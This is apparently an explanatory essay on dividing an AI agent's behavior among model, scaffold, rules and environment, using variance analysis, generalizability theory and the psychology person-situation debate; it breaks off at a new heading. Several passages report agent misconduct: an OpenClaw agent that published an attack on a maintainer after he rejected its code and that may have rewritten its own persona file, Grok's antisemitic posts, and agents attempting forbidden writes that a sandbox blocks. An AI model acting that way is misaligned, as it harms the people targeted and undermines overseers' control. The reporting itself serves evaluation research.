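# How Much of an AI Agent's Behavior Comes from the Model and How Much from Its Scaffold

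## What are the parts of an agent, and what could it mean for behavior to belong to one of them?

An AI agent is a computer system in which a language model uses software tools to carry out tasks, such as searching files, running commands, sending messages or booking a flight. A language model is a program trained on large amounts of text to produce more text. Other software assembles the text that the model receives, carries out the actions it requests and returns the results to it. The same model can act quite differently inside different software, under different instructions or among different users. Yet when an agent repairs a program or deletes the wrong folder, people tend to credit or blame the model, because they know its name. How much of an agent's behavior comes from the model matters to anyone who has to choose a model, test one for safety or find out why an agent misbehaved.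 Psychologists have long argued over a similar question, whether people's conduct comes from their character or their situation.

### A coding agent at work

*Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes how OpenAI's coding agent Codex handles a request. Suppose a user asks it to fix a function that crashes when it receives an empty list. The surrounding software first builds a prompt, which is the text the model will respond to. The prompt contains general instructions, descriptions of the available tools (a shell for running commands, a planning tool, perhaps web search), a message about permissions, any standing instructions from the user, the current folder, and then the user's request. The model responds with either a message to the user or a request for a tool call, such as running the project's tests. A tool call request is only text, so the software has to run the command.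 The output depends on the project's files, and the software appends it to the prompt and queries the model again.

The output shows where the crash occurs. Over the next few rounds, the model outputs requests to read the file, edit it and rerun the tests. It may also output a request that isn't allowed, such as changing a folder outside the project. The permissions message lists which folders can be changed and when to seek the user's approval, but this text has an effect only if the model's output conforms to it. The sandbox, a restricted environment in which commands run, blocks the change whatever the model outputs. Bolin notes that the sandbox covers only Codex's own shell tool, so tools that users connect from elsewhere need their own guardrails. Once the tests pass, the model generates a message to the user instead of another tool call, and the software treats that as the end of the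 turn.

This small repair involved four parts. The model is the trained language model, with its weights (the numbers set by training) fixed; it produces the text and the tool calls. The scaffold, which many engineers call a harness, is the software around the model. It builds the prompt, offers tools, keeps memory, retries and determines when to stop. Rules are instructions or prohibitions addressed to the agent, whether merely written down or enforced by software. The environment is everything the agent encounters while acting, which here includes the files, the tests, the bug and the user. One complete attempt from start to stop is a run, and its record is a trajectory.

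Bulut (2026), in *Model or Scaffold?*, separates model from scaffold in much the same way. The model reads the bug report and writes code, while the scaffold controls what the model sees of the project, which tools it has, how many retries it gets and which patch is chosen as final. Nobody ever observes either one working without the other. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, a January 2026 guide to testing, states that anyone who evaluates an agent evaluates the harness and the model together.

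### Where the borders are a matter of convention

Although the system prompt (the general instructions at the top of the prompt) looks like part of the scaffold, it can depend on the model. Codex loads instructions written for the particular model unless the user supplies others, so switching models also changes part of the prompt. It is up to the experimenter to decide whether to count that text as part of the model or the scaffold, preferably before looking at the results.

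Persona files are harder to assign to one part of an agent. OpenClaw, a popular agent program, loads a folder of text files at the start of each session, including SOUL.md for personality, AGENTS.md for operating rules and MEMORY.md for what the agent has recorded. For *Behavioral Determinants of Deployed AI Agents in Social Networks*, Wilson, Dang and colleagues (2026) ran thirteen OpenClaw agents for a week on Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, and varied the persona file, the model or the operating rules one at a time. The four agents that differed in persona averaged between 9 and 261 words per post or comment, while the four that differed in model averaged between 96 and 216. Persona had the largest effect on length, but the persona file of the agent that averaged nine words included an instruction to speak rarely, which is a rule in the ordinary sense. The result could therefore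 be credited to the scaffold, the rules or "personality", depending on how one classifies SOUL.md. It is also weak evidence for any of the three, because the study ran only one agent per configuration.

The same file can also become memory. *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me* (AI Incident Database, 2026) reproduces Scott Shambaugh's account of an OpenClaw agent, MJ Rathbun, that published an attack on him after he rejected its code for Matplotlib, a plotting library he helps maintain. The agent's SOUL.md file included an instruction not to stand down and ended with an invitation to update the file as it learned who it was. The operator, who came forward anonymously, could not say when some of the combative lines had appeared. Shambaugh thinks it most likely that the operator wrote some of the file and the agent added to it, but he gives a 20 percent chance that the operator directed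 the attack and a 5 percent chance that no agent existed. The operator had also been switching among models from several companies. Only a folder of text, which the agent may have partly rewritten, lasted from one session to the next.

Other designers forbid the agent to edit its persona file. The file in *Is this machine playing?* (2026) ends with an instruction not to modify it, while Wilson and colleagues withheld permission to write to the file. The same piece of scaffold can therefore come with an invitation to edit it, a written prohibition or an enforced one.

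*SemaClaw* (2026) describes a scaffold that stores persona and memory separately, arguing that an agent that mixes them will change unpredictably as its memory grows. In *Reproducible Social Structure Emerges From Free-Form Interaction Among LLM Agents* (2026), researchers swapped the personas and memories of two agents independently and tested all four combinations, which makes sense only if persona and memory are distinct factors.

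*Functional Selves and AI Welfare* (Yoshizawa and Kanai, 2026) points out that an agent's information can be stored in the model's weights, in the current prompt or in external files, and that these distinctions are not absolute. Further training can move information from files into weights. An agent can keep its files when its model changes, although the new model may use the same notes differently. Even when the model stays the same, a persona file does not guarantee the persona. *The Persona Is Still There, but Who Is Speaking?* (2026) reports experiments on an agent named Paul that ran on Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.5. When asked who it was, the agent sometimes answered as Paul, describing the model as machinery "under the hood", and sometimes simply as Claude.

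One workable convention is to classify text by what it does. An instruction to do or avoid something is a rule, wherever it is stored, and the software that stores, selects and inserts text is scaffold. A persona file usually contains both rules and description, so a study that varies the file varies both.

### B = f(M, S, C)

*Deployment-Relevant Alignment Cannot Be Inferred from Model-Level Evaluation Alone* (Vishwarupe, Flechais and colleagues, 2026) expresses the behavior of a system in use as B = f(M, S, C). M is the model's weights. S is the scaffolding, which in this paper includes the prompt, memory, document retrieval, user interface and tools. C is the context of deployment, meaning the users, the field of work and the arrangements for oversight.

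Their argument rests on a thought experiment about two clinical assistants with identical weights. Assistant A passes each question to the model and returns the first response. Assistant B wraps the model in a scaffold that makes it collect the patient's history, current medications and known allergies before it recommends anything. A user asks both about a drug interaction. A answers the question as asked, while B points out the missing information and makes no recommendation until the user supplies it.

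Testing the model alone, however thoroughly, gives the same result for both assistants because M is the same in both. But A and B behave differently, so no method of inferring behavior from that result can be right about both. Statisticians call a quantity non-identifiable when the available evidence fits more than one value of it, and here more tests of the model alone would not help. To infer behavior from such tests, the tester has to hold S and C fixed or show that they make no difference. Vishwarupe and colleagues argue that neither condition typically holds in deployed systems.

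Nobody can test a model's weights without some scaffold, because even a bare question is a prompt. Vishwarupe and colleagues therefore distinguish four levels of evidence: properties that training gives the model, single responses to fixed inputs, behavior over a longer interaction, and how a whole system works inside an organization. They object to using evidence from one level to draw conclusions about another, mainly to using scored responses to support claims about deployed systems.

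Cases like the clinical one also occur in real products. In March and April 2026, users complained that Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, had become less intelligent and more forgetful. In *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, Anthropic traced the complaints to three changes in the product. Engineers had lowered the default setting for how long the model reasons. A bug had erased the model's earlier reasoning on every turn once a session had sat idle for an hour. A new line in the system prompt had capped the length of messages, which lowered two models' scores on one evaluation by 3 percent. The service that other programs use to reach the models was unaffected, so a test that bypassed Claude Code would have missed all three problems.

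The non-identifiability argument is sound, but it doesn't establish how wrong a prediction from the model alone would be. If most scaffolds changed behavior only a little, testing the model would be good enough in practice. The argument also applies to predicting from the scaffold alone, since an experiment with four scaffolds in the same paper found that a scaffold that works with one model may fail with another. The formula also doesn't require f to be a sum in which each variable contributes a separate amount.

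Other schemes divide the model's surroundings differently. *From Question Answering to Task Completion* (Guo, Hao and colleagues, 2026) defines an agent as a model plus a harness, and treats the goal and the environment as conditions of a particular run. Its harness includes permission gates and sandboxes, whereas Vishwarupe and colleagues assign oversight to the context. Neither scheme treats rules as a separate part, but doing so makes it possible to ask what happens when a prohibition changes and the software does not.

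*Detecting Scaling Factors Beyond the Model*, presented at the machine-learning conference ICLR in 2026, divides an agent into Model, Scaffold and World Reference. It focuses on performance, particularly reports that AI systems have solved open mathematical problems. Such a success may depend heavily on how someone split the problem into subgoals, what knowledge the agent could access, and Lean, a program that checks proofs mechanically. The framework includes a reporting template with the headings Identity, Policy, Budget and Trace. Applying it to public reports of solved problems revealed gaps in the information needed to separate the model's contribution from that of the support around it. World Reference concerns workspace and knowledge, while the C of Vishwarupe and colleagues is mostly people and institutions. The environment as defined above includes both. Lean could reasonably count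 as a tool in the scaffold or as part of the world that the agent consults, so the boundary between scaffold and world also needs a decision.

### Three meanings of "belongs to the model"

Even when people agree on an agent's parts, the word "belongs" is still ambiguous. Bulut asks how much of an agent's score on a public leaderboard belongs to the model, meaning how much of the variation in scores among agents with various models and scaffolds corresponds to which model they use. The answer describes a collection of agents and can change with the collection. If all of a company's agents run on the same model, no difference among them can correspond to the model, even though it writes every line of code they produce.

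Someone investigating an incident usually wants to know whether the agent would have done one particular thing with a different model. In July 2025 Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI, posted antisemitic messages on the social network X. According to Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025), xAI ran ablations, meaning trials with parts removed, and identified a few lines of instructions as responsible, including one about not being afraid to offend. *xAI apologizes for Grok's 'horrific behavior'* quotes the company as calling the cause "independent of the underlying language model". Musk, however, blamed the model. In a post quoted in Maginative's *Elon Musk's xAI apologizes for Grok's antisemitic rants that praised Hitler* (2025), he wrote that he had spent hours on the system prompt but that too much "garbage" was coming in from the foundation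 model.

Both explanations can be true. Removing the lines might have prevented the posts, and so might giving the same lines to a model with different training. An act can belong to several parts at once in this sense, and their shares need not add up to 100 percent. Trials that only remove instructions cannot show what another model would have done with them, which requires swapping the model. One changed outcome after a swap proves little because agents vary from run to run. In a system like Codex, swapping the model also changes part of the prompt.

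A stronger claim is that the behavior persists when everything except the model changes. Arize's *Tips from Anthropic on building agent evals you can trust* recounts a case from an Anthropic engineer, Buleandra, in which a newer model scored better than expected on an evaluation involving database queries. The model tended to add a clause that limits the number of results, which happened to avoid a defect in the harness. After Buleandra fixed the harness, much of the improvement disappeared. Swapping the model had raised the score, but much of the gain depended on the defect in that particular harness.

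Some behaviors persist across more changes of scaffold than others. Anthropic describes Claude Opus 4.7 as wordier than its predecessor, and used further training, prompting and interface changes to counter this. If a tendency comes with a model but a line of instructions can suppress it, it belongs to the model only over some range of scaffolds, and claims about it should specify that range. A behavior may also persist in every scaffold because all models share it. If every model stopped calling tools once the tests had passed, that behavior would survive any change of scaffold but explain none of the differences between agents. The model's contribution is even harder to separate from the scaffold's when developers train a model inside the scaffold it will later run in.

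### Success, working habits and misconduct

"Behavior" is too broad a term for the question to have a single answer. In the bug repair, it includes whether the function ends up working. It also includes how the agent went about the repair, such as whether it read the file before editing, how often it ran the tests, and how long its messages were. Finally, it includes whether the agent did something it should not have, for example by deleting the failing test or writing outside the project. Descript, which makes video-editing software, built its evaluations around a similar list, which Anthropic's guide quotes as "don't break things, do what I asked, and do it well".

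These can differ in practice. The same guide mentions a simulated flight booking in which Claude Opus 4.5 found a loophole in the airline's policy. The evaluation as written scored this as a failure, though the user got a better solution. Whether it was also misconduct depends on whether one judges it by the policy's wording or its purpose. A high success rate also doesn't show how an agent works. *The Anatomy of Harness Engineering* (Mullen and Gunderman, 2026) describes developers new to harness engineering who see a composite score move by a few points without knowing why, and recommends separate tests for the behaviors one expects.

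*From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) recommends that evaluations describe the model, harness and environment separately, and that they distinguish between what an agent attempted, what it completed, what complied with policy and what someone verified from outside. Separating attempts from completed actions matters a great deal for misconduct. If a sandbox blocks every forbidden change, no model will complete a violation, but models may differ widely in how often they attempt one.

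## How is the spread in behavior divided among model, scaffold and situation?

Researchers can measure each of these behaviors as a number, such as the percentage of tasks an agent completes, the length of its messages or how often it attempts something forbidden. These numbers vary from run to run. For every behavior, the same standard statistical method, analysis of variance, divides that spread among its sources.

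Wang, Zhao and Ding (2026), in *MedicalHarness*, use the method to compare agents on medical tasks. They write each score as a sum of five terms:

score = grand mean + model effect + scaffold effect + interaction + run-to-run noise

The grand mean is the average of all the scores. A model's effect is its average score across all scaffolds and runs minus the grand mean, and a scaffold's effect is its average score across all models and runs minus the grand mean. If these effects add up, the expected score for a model–scaffold pair is the grand mean plus the two effects. The interaction is the pair's actual average minus that expected score, and noise is a single run's score minus its pair's average.

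### A small table worked by hand

Suppose a study runs two models, A and B, twice in each of two scaffolds, X and Y. The invented scores below are percentages of tasks completed.

| | Scaffold X | Scaffold Y | Model's average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 75 and 69 (average 72) | 63 and 57 (average 60) | 66 |
| Model B | 47 and 41 (average 44) | 51 and 45 (average 48) | 46 |
| Scaffold's average | 58 | 54 | 56 |

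The grand mean is 56, so A's effect is +10 and B's is −10, while X's is +2 and Y's is −2. If the effects added up, A would average 56 + 10 + 2 = 68 in scaffold X. It actually averages 72, so the interaction for that pair is +4. The same calculation gives −4 for A in Y, −4 for B in X and +4 for B in Y. Each run is 3 points from its pair's average.

Squaring the effects before adding them keeps positive and negative ones from canceling. The model effect is 10 points up or down in each of the eight runs, so its sum of squares is 8 × 10² = 800. The scaffold's sum is 8 × 2² = 32, the interaction's is 8 × 4² = 128 and the noise's is 8 × 3² = 72, for a total of 1,032. Subtracting 56 from each of the eight scores, squaring the results and adding them up also gives 1,032, so the four parts account for the whole spread. The model accounts for 78 percent of the total, the scaffold for 3 percent, the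 interaction for 12 percent and noise for 7 percent.

The scaffold would matter a good deal to anyone who uses only model A, even though its share of the spread is 3 percent. Moving A from scaffold Y to scaffold X raises its score by 12 points. The same move lowers model B's score by 4 points, so the two changes partly cancel in the scaffold averages.

Readers therefore need to know where a study has counted the interaction. Wang and colleagues add it to the scaffold's main effect and call the sum the harness share, which would be 16 percent here. Adding it to the model's main effect would be equally valid and would give 90 percent, but the two figures together would count the interaction twice and total more than 100 percent. *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) uses "harness variance" for two different quantities. One is the variance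 (the average squared distance from the mean) of a single model's scores across harnesses, which includes the interaction. The other is the variance of the harnesses' average scores, which excludes it. In the invented table, the first is 20 when averaged over the two models, and the second is 4.

### Why each pair needs more than one run

Now suppose the study had run each pair only once. It might have recorded 69 and 63 for model A, and 47 and 45 for model B. The averages for models and scaffolds would be the same as before, but the interaction would account for 1 percent of the spread. With the other four runs (75 and 57 for A, 41 and 51 for B), it would account for 32 percent. With only one run per pair, we can't tell whether a departure from simple addition is a real interaction or chance variation in that run.

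Bulut's analysis of coding leaderboards has this problem because most pairs there have only one run. Its "pair" term therefore mixes the interaction with noise and any other differences between runs, such as a newer version of the scaffold. Wang and colleagues avoided the problem by running five models in five scaffolds three times on each of 107 tasks, for a total of 8,025 runs. The repeats were necessary because on workflows with clinical data, where agents rarely succeeded, run-to-run noise made up 40 percent of the spread in average scores, slightly more than the model's share. On browser tasks, noise made up 8 percent.

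### Crossed and confounded designs

If each model runs only in its own scaffold, repeating the runs can't separate the model's effect from the scaffold's. If the study had tested only A in X and B in Y, it would have found averages of 72 and 48. The 24-point gap could come entirely from the models, entirely from the scaffolds or from any mixture of the two, and more runs of the same pairs would only measure the gap more precisely. Statisticians call such factors confounded. A crossed design avoids this by running every model in every scaffold.

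Three of the four pairs would be enough if model and scaffold did not interact. Scaffold X adds 12 points to A's score, so adding 12 to B's score of 48 in scaffold Y would give its score in scaffold X as 60. The actual average in the table is 44. Researchers can therefore use partly crossed data to divide the spread between model and scaffold only if they assume something about the pairs nobody ran.

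Public leaderboards are mostly like this because developers submit whichever pairs they like. Of the 111 models in Bulut's data from SWE-bench Verified, a test in which agents fix real software bugs, 93 appeared in only one scaffold. The statistical software still produced shares, but for most runs they depended on its built-in assumptions about how model and scaffold effects are distributed. Bulut then kept only a set of runs in which every model appeared in at least two scaffolds and every scaffold with at least two models. This left 35 of 166 runs, which were too few for a precise estimate, and the model's share could plausibly be anywhere from 54 to 93 percent.

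Zhang and colleagues accept two kinds of comparison between models. In a locked-harness protocol, all models run in one disclosed scaffold. In a factorial protocol, every model runs in every scaffold. Locking the scaffold takes fewer runs, but the result holds only for that scaffold. In the invented table, for example, model A leads model B by 28 points in scaffold X but by 12 in scaffold Y.

### A share depends on what was sampled

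Even a perfectly crossed study gives shares only for the models and scaffolds in it. If the models' effects have a standard deviation (the square root of the variance) of 10 points and the scaffolds' effects have a standard deviation of 5 points, the variances are 100 and 25. Ignoring interaction and noise, the model's share is then 100/125, or 80 percent. If the same scaffolds were tested with closely matched models whose effects had a standard deviation of 2 points, the models' variance would be 4 and their share would fall to 4/29, or 14 percent, even though the scaffolds would make just as much difference in points.

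Similarly, in the medical study, whether the model or the scaffold mattered more on questions about long patient histories depended on which models the analysis included. Wang and colleagues divided the average variance from changing the scaffold by the average variance from changing the model. Both averages include the interaction, so the ratio exceeds 1 only if the scaffold's main effect is larger than the model's. The ratio was 0.64 for all five models and 1.45 for the three they present as their main ones.

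How to read a general claim also depends on the sample. Zhang and colleagues argue that the harness often matters more than the model, but they restrict this to long tasks and to frontier models of comparable ability. Choosing comparable models makes the model variance small before anyone has tested a scaffold. The claim could still be false, since even similar models might differ more than scaffolds do, and it may be useful to someone choosing among the leading models, but it doesn't apply to language models in general. A study should report differences in points alongside the shares, because the point differences between scaffolds don't shrink when somebody adds a very weak model to the sample.

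### Fixed and random effects

A researcher may want to know about the particular scaffolds in a study or about scaffolds in general. Statisticians treat the scaffold as a fixed factor in the first case and as a random factor in the second, where the scaffolds studied are a sample from a larger set. The shares in the hand-worked example describe only its eight scores. Estimating what other models and scaffolds would show requires allowing for chance in which ones the study included.

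The correction starts by dividing each sum of squares by its degrees of freedom, the number of values free to vary. In the invented table that number is 1 for the model, the scaffold and the interaction, and 4 for noise, which gives 800, 32, 128 and 18. The last figure is the noise variance. Noise inflates the interaction figure, so subtracting 18 from 128 and dividing by the two runs per pair gives an interaction variance of 55. The interaction in turn inflates the model figure, so subtracting 128 from 800 and dividing by the four runs per model gives a model variance of 168. The same calculation for the scaffold, (32 − 128)/4, gives −24.

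A variance can't be negative, so the usual remedy, according to Shavelson and Webb's *Generalizability Theory* (1981), is to replace the negative estimate with zero. The shares then become 70 percent for the model, 0 for the scaffold, 23 for the interaction and 7 for noise. Shavelson and Webb call the instability of such estimates the Achilles heel of generalizability theory, and two scaffolds are far too few to estimate how much scaffolds vary in general.

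### Adding the situation

The table has no column for tasks because each score is an average over the same tasks, as in the study by Wang and colleagues. Averaging removes the differences between easy and hard tasks from the spread. Keeping them could make the model's share much smaller for the same runs, because the total spread would be larger.

Including the situation as a third factor adds a main effect for each task to the formula, positive for easy tasks and negative for hard ones. It also adds interactions between model and task, between scaffold and task, and among all three. A scaffold that is good at browsing but poor at editing files might have no main effect and still determine which tasks an agent completes.

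The intraclass correlation is a simpler measure that considers one factor at a time. It is the variance between groups divided by the total variance. If each group is a model and each observation is a run, it is the share of the variance across individual runs that is associated with the model. It is also the expected correlation between two runs drawn at random from the same group.

*Stochasticity in Agentic Evaluations* (Mustahsan, Lim and colleagues, 2025) used tasks as the groups and studied one agent at a time. Each question in GAIA, a test for AI assistants that use tools, was run 64 times. On the hardest questions, an agent based on GPT-4o was right 6.6 percent of the time, with an intraclass correlation of 0.30, which means about 70 percent of the spread was between runs of the same question. An agent based on GPT-5 was right 44.2 percent of the time, with an intraclass correlation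 of 0.63.

The paper recommends trusting an improvement in accuracy only if the intraclass correlation also rises, but this is too strict. An agent that always solves the easy half of a test and never solves the hard half has an intraclass correlation of 1, because the question alone determines the result. If an improved version still solves every easy question and now solves each hard question half the time, its accuracy rises from 50 to 75 percent, but its intraclass correlation drops to 0.33. The correlation drops only because the agent now sometimes solves questions it used to fail every time.

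### What averaging does

A model that explains only a small share of the variance in single runs can still make a dependable difference over many runs. Suppose that out of every 100 units of variance in single runs, 10 come from the model and 90 from everything else. If the other influences are independent from run to run, averaging n runs divides their variance by n and leaves the model's variance unchanged. With 36 runs, the 90 units become 2.5, and the model accounts for 10/12.5, or 80 percent, of the variance in the averages.

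Psychologists call this ratio the reliability of the average. Charles Spearman and William Brown independently published the general formula in 1910. If r is the reliability of one observation, the reliability of the average of n is nr/(1 + (n − 1)r), which here is 3.6/4.5 = 0.80. The formula describes how well averages distinguish the models, not how well we can predict a model's next run. In a single run, 90 percent of the variance still comes from sources other than the model.

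The independence condition is easy to violate. Suppose that 30 of the 90 units come from the interaction between model and scaffold, and the other 60 are noise. If all 36 runs of each model use the same scaffold, the noise shrinks to 1.7 units but the interaction stays at 30. The reliability is then 10/41.7, or 0.24, as a measure of how the models differ across scaffolds. Two sets of 36 runs in that one scaffold would still agree closely, and someone comparing them might mistake that agreement for evidence about the models.

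### How far does a score carry over?

Lee Cronbach and colleagues developed generalizability theory to deal with this problem, in a 1963 article and a 1972 book. Older test theory had combined everything that disturbs a score into a single error term. They divided that error among the conditions of measurement, such as test forms, examiners and occasions, which the theory calls facets. A person's "universe score" is the average over all the observations that the user of the test would accept as equally good. Reliability is then how accurately the observed score estimates that average, so it depends on which conditions the user would accept.

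Shavelson and Webb illustrate the theory with a study of 20 disaster survivors. Two interviewers spoke to each survivor, and two raters scored the interviews for anxiety. The variance between survivors was 1.84, and the variance from the interaction between survivor and interviewer was 1.82. The interaction between survivor and rater was much smaller, at 0.27, and 1.58 was unexplained. The generalizability coefficient is the variance between survivors divided by the sum of that variance and the error that can change their ranking. It was 0.33 for one interviewer and one rater, and 0.56 for two of each.

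Researchers can use such estimates to plan the next study. Doubling the interviewers to four would raise the coefficient to 0.70, while doubling the raters to four would raise it only to 0.61, because raters were not the main source of error. Kishore (2026), in *How many prompts, models, and runs?*, makes similar projections for language models that grade writing, using simulated data. Five runs of one model with one prompt raise the coefficient from 0.74 to 0.78, while four runs divided among two models and two prompts raise it to 0.88. The coefficient also depends on whether a factor is treated as fixed. For a panel of three models with four prompts, it is 0.93 if the models represent capable models in general and 0.98 if they are treated as fixed, in which case the result applies only to those three.

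For agents, the choice of what to rank has an even larger effect. *Agent Evaluation Reliability* (Hardy, Azam and colleagues, 2026) applied the theory to nine benchmarks from the Holistic Agent Leaderboard, which collects results for many models and scaffolds. The coefficients were between 0.94 and 0.99 for ranking model–scaffold pairs, but between 0.15 and 0.84 for ranking the models themselves. A company that will deploy a particular pair benefits from any good match between the two, so it can count the interaction as signal, while someone who wants to know which model is better across scaffolds has to count it as error.

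Adding tasks cannot remove that error. As the number of tasks grows, the coefficient for ranking models on one benchmark approaches a ceiling. This ceiling equals the model variance divided by the sum of the model variance and the interaction variance per scaffold (the interaction variance divided by the number of scaffolds). With the corrected variances from the invented table, the ceiling is 168/(168 + 55) = 0.75 for one scaffold and 0.92 for four. Hardy and colleagues calculated that unlimited tasks would raise the coefficient from 0.148 to 0.153 on Online-Mind2Web, a benchmark of web tasks. Their benchmarks had only two or three scaffolds each, so the exact numbers are uncertain, but the existence of a ceiling follows from the algebra.

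These coefficients apply only to rankings. A scaffold that lowers every model's score by 10 points does not change the ranking, but it can change whether a model exceeds a fixed threshold. Absolute scores therefore need a separate coefficient that also counts such shifts as error. Hardy and colleagues found that this coefficient was substantially lower than the ranking coefficient on every benchmark.

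The same calculation for safety tests gives a much less certain answer. *Safety Under Scaffolding* (2026) analyzes five models in four scaffolds on four benchmarks and finds a coefficient of 0.25. About 59 percent of the variance came from the interaction between model and benchmark, meaning that the models' ranking changed from one kind of safety test to another. Using eight scaffolds and twelve benchmarks would raise the coefficient to a projected 0.51. But repeatedly and randomly resampling the five models gave a 95 percent interval of 0 to 0.88 for the original coefficient. Five models are too few to show how well, if at all, a safety ranking would carry over to other scaffolds and tests.

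## What did psychologists find when they asked whether conduct comes from the person or the situation?

Psychologists were comparing the same people in different situations decades before generalizability theory existed. Most of them were looking for cross-situational consistency, the degree to which people who rank high on a behavior in one situation also rank high in another. People can be consistent in this sense even if their behavior changes with the situation. *The Person-Situation Debate*, a W. W. Norton textbook chapter by the psychologist David Funder, uses talking as an example. Nearly everyone talks more at a party than in line at the Department of Motor Vehicles, but the most talkative guest will probably also be the most talkative person in line.

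Psychologists usually measure consistency with the correlation coefficient, which runs from −1 to +1. If it is close to 1, people rank in nearly the same order when the situation changes. If it is close to 0, their behavior in one situation does little to predict their behavior in the other.

### Ten thousand schoolchildren

In 1928 Hugh Hartshorne and Mark May published the first part of a large study of children's character. Krahé (1992), in *Personality and Social Psychology*, traces the controversy to this study and the reply it provoked. Hartshorne and May gave more than 10,000 schoolchildren chances to cheat, lie and steal, apparently without risk of being caught, and secretly recorded what they did. They tested each kind of dishonesty in several ways. For example, a child might be able to steal money at a party, during a game or in the classroom.

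The correlations between the tests ranged from −0.003 to 0.312. A child who stole in one setting was at most slightly more likely than other children to cheat or lie in another. Hartshorne and May concluded that children had no general disposition toward dishonesty and that deceit depended mainly on the situation.

A year later, Theodore Newcomb got a similar result from daily records of behavior, such as how much of the time a boy talked at the table and how often he worked or played alone. The average correlation across situations was about 0.14. According to *Integrative Science of the Person*, the result shocked Newcomb and eventually led him to become a social psychologist.

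In 1937, Gordon Allport objected that Hartshorne and May had decided for themselves which acts counted as signs of the same trait. A child might lie because he fears punishment, yet have no reason to steal because he has plenty of pocket money. His behavior would then follow a regular pattern that had little to do with honesty. Allport also pointed out that a correlation across thousands of children does not describe any one of them. Krahé illustrates this with an imaginary group of four people observed in two situations. If two of them behave the same way both times and the other two change dramatically, the group's correlation may be low even though half its members were consistent.

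Allport's objections count against the conclusion that individual children behaved haphazardly, but they do less to support the idea that honesty is a general trait. If lying and stealing have different causes in different children, a single honesty score will still poorly predict which children will steal.

### The 0.30 ceiling

Walter Mischel's book *Personality and Assessment* (1968) turned these scattered results into a crisis for personality psychology. Mischel reviewed research on many traits and found little evidence of consistency outside intellectual abilities. He proposed the term "personality coefficient" for the correlation of 0.20 to 0.30 that researchers kept finding between trait questionnaires and measures of behavior other than questionnaires. Funder (2009) recounts in *Persons, behaviors and situations* that Richard Nisbett later raised the supposed upper limit on this correlation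 to 0.40. Critics of traits applied the same limit to correlations between people's behavior in one situation and their behavior in another.

Squaring a correlation gives the share of variance that two measures have in common, so a correlation of 0.30 corresponds to 9 percent. If a researcher observes everyone in the same situation, differences between situations cannot explain any of the other 91 percent, which includes the effects of other traits, people's differing reactions to that particular situation, measurement error and chance. Situationists, who held that behavior depends mainly on circumstances, often argued as if the situation accounted for all of the 91 percent.

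A correlation of 0.30 is also more useful than the 9 percent of variance it explains suggests. Suppose that half of a group will succeed in a training program and that a personality test divides the group into higher- and lower-scoring halves. If the correlation between test half and success is 0.30, 65 percent of the higher scorers succeed and 35 percent of the lower scorers do. Predicting success for the higher scorers and failure for the lower scorers would be right 65 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing. A correlation of 0.40 raises this to 70 percent. Better predictions could save an employer money if the training is expensive, though many would still be wrong. These figures assume an even split between success and failure, and the results are less encouraging for rare behaviors.

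The two sides disagreed partly because they trusted different kinds of data. In 1977 Jack Block distinguished ratings by observers, people's reports about themselves, and behavior recorded in standardized tests or laboratories. Ratings and self-reports gave good evidence of consistency, while the results from recorded behavior were erratic. Situationists preferred recorded behavior because it seemed more objective. They suspected that observers were imposing order on what they saw, and that people who described themselves consistently might still act inconsistently. Defenders of traits replied that self-ratings often agreed with other people's ratings, and that few researchers had checked whether the laboratory measures were reliable. Reliability was a concern because a single laboratory act, even if measured objectively, can be a poor sample of how someone usually behaves.

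### Famous situations on the same scale

If a correlation of 0.40 makes personality unimportant, the effects of situations ought to be much larger. This was hard to check because trait researchers reported correlations, while experimenters usually reported differences between groups. In 1983 Funder and Daniel Ozer converted the results of several famous experiments into correlations.

In a 1973 experiment, John Darley and Daniel Batson sent seminary students to another building to give a talk. On the way, each student passed a man who seemed to need medical help. About 63 percent of the students with time to spare stopped to help, compared with 10 percent of those in a great hurry. Measures of the students' religious personality did not predict who would stop. The correlation between hurry and helping was only −0.39, a weaker effect of the situation than the percentages might suggest.

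The other experiments gave similar figures. In work by Darley and Bibb Latané, the correlation between the number of bystanders and helping was −0.38. Leon Festinger and Merrill Carlsmith paid participants to tell someone that a dull task was interesting, and the correlation between the size of the payment and the later change in attitude was −0.36. In Stanley Milgram's experiments, an experimenter ordered participants to give what they believed were electric shocks to another person. Obedience correlated at 0.42 with the victim's isolation and 0.36 with the closeness of the authority figure.

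Most situational effects are smaller than those in these classic demonstrations. The W. W. Norton chapter cites a later review of social psychology experiments in which the typical effect corresponded to a correlation of 0.21, and about two-thirds of effects were between 0.06 and 0.36.

Funder and Ozer's comparison counters the claim that small trait correlations prove that situations are powerful. It doesn't show that persons and situations matter equally, because correlations, like variance shares, depend on how much the people and situations in a study differ. If the late students had been only slightly late, for example, they would presumably have behaved more like those who had time to spare, and the correlation would have been smaller.

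### One occasion or many

In 1979, Seymour Epstein challenged the ceiling on different grounds. He argued that a trait is a tendency over many occasions, so researchers should not expect it to predict a single act very well. He found that people's average behavior over many occasions was much more stable than their behavior on a single occasion, as the Spearman–Brown formula implies for equivalent occasions.

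But Mischel and Philip Peake reported in 1982 that behaviors related to friendliness and conscientiousness were highly stable when the same or similar situations recurred and showed little consistency across different ones. They proposed that psychologists stop looking for consistency across situations and treat personality as stability over time.

An invented example shows how both findings can be correct. Suppose that, within any one situation, 10 of every 100 units of variance among people come from lasting differences that appear everywhere, 20 come from lasting differences peculiar to that situation, and 70 come from chance. The correlations between averages then depend on what the researcher averages:

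| What the researcher compares | Correlation |
|---|---|
| Two single observations in the same situation | 0.30 |
| Two single observations in different situations | 0.10 |
| Two averages of 20 observations, all in the same situation | 0.90 |
| Two averages of 20 observations, one from each of two situations | 0.30 |
| Two averages, each taken over 20 different situations | 0.69 |

People look very consistent over time if the situation stays the same, but only averages over many situations reveal the general tendency.

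Whether averaging solves the problem depends on what someone wants to predict. A person choosing a roommate can benefit from knowing how candidates behave on average across everyday situations, but averaging discards the information needed to predict how a roommate will react to one particular quarrel. For this reason, Patry argues in *Situation specificity and biases in assessments* that Epstein and others did not solve the consistency problem. Most of their methods treated the effects of situations as error, although those effects may be part of what a psychologist is trying to understand.

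### Crossing persons with situations

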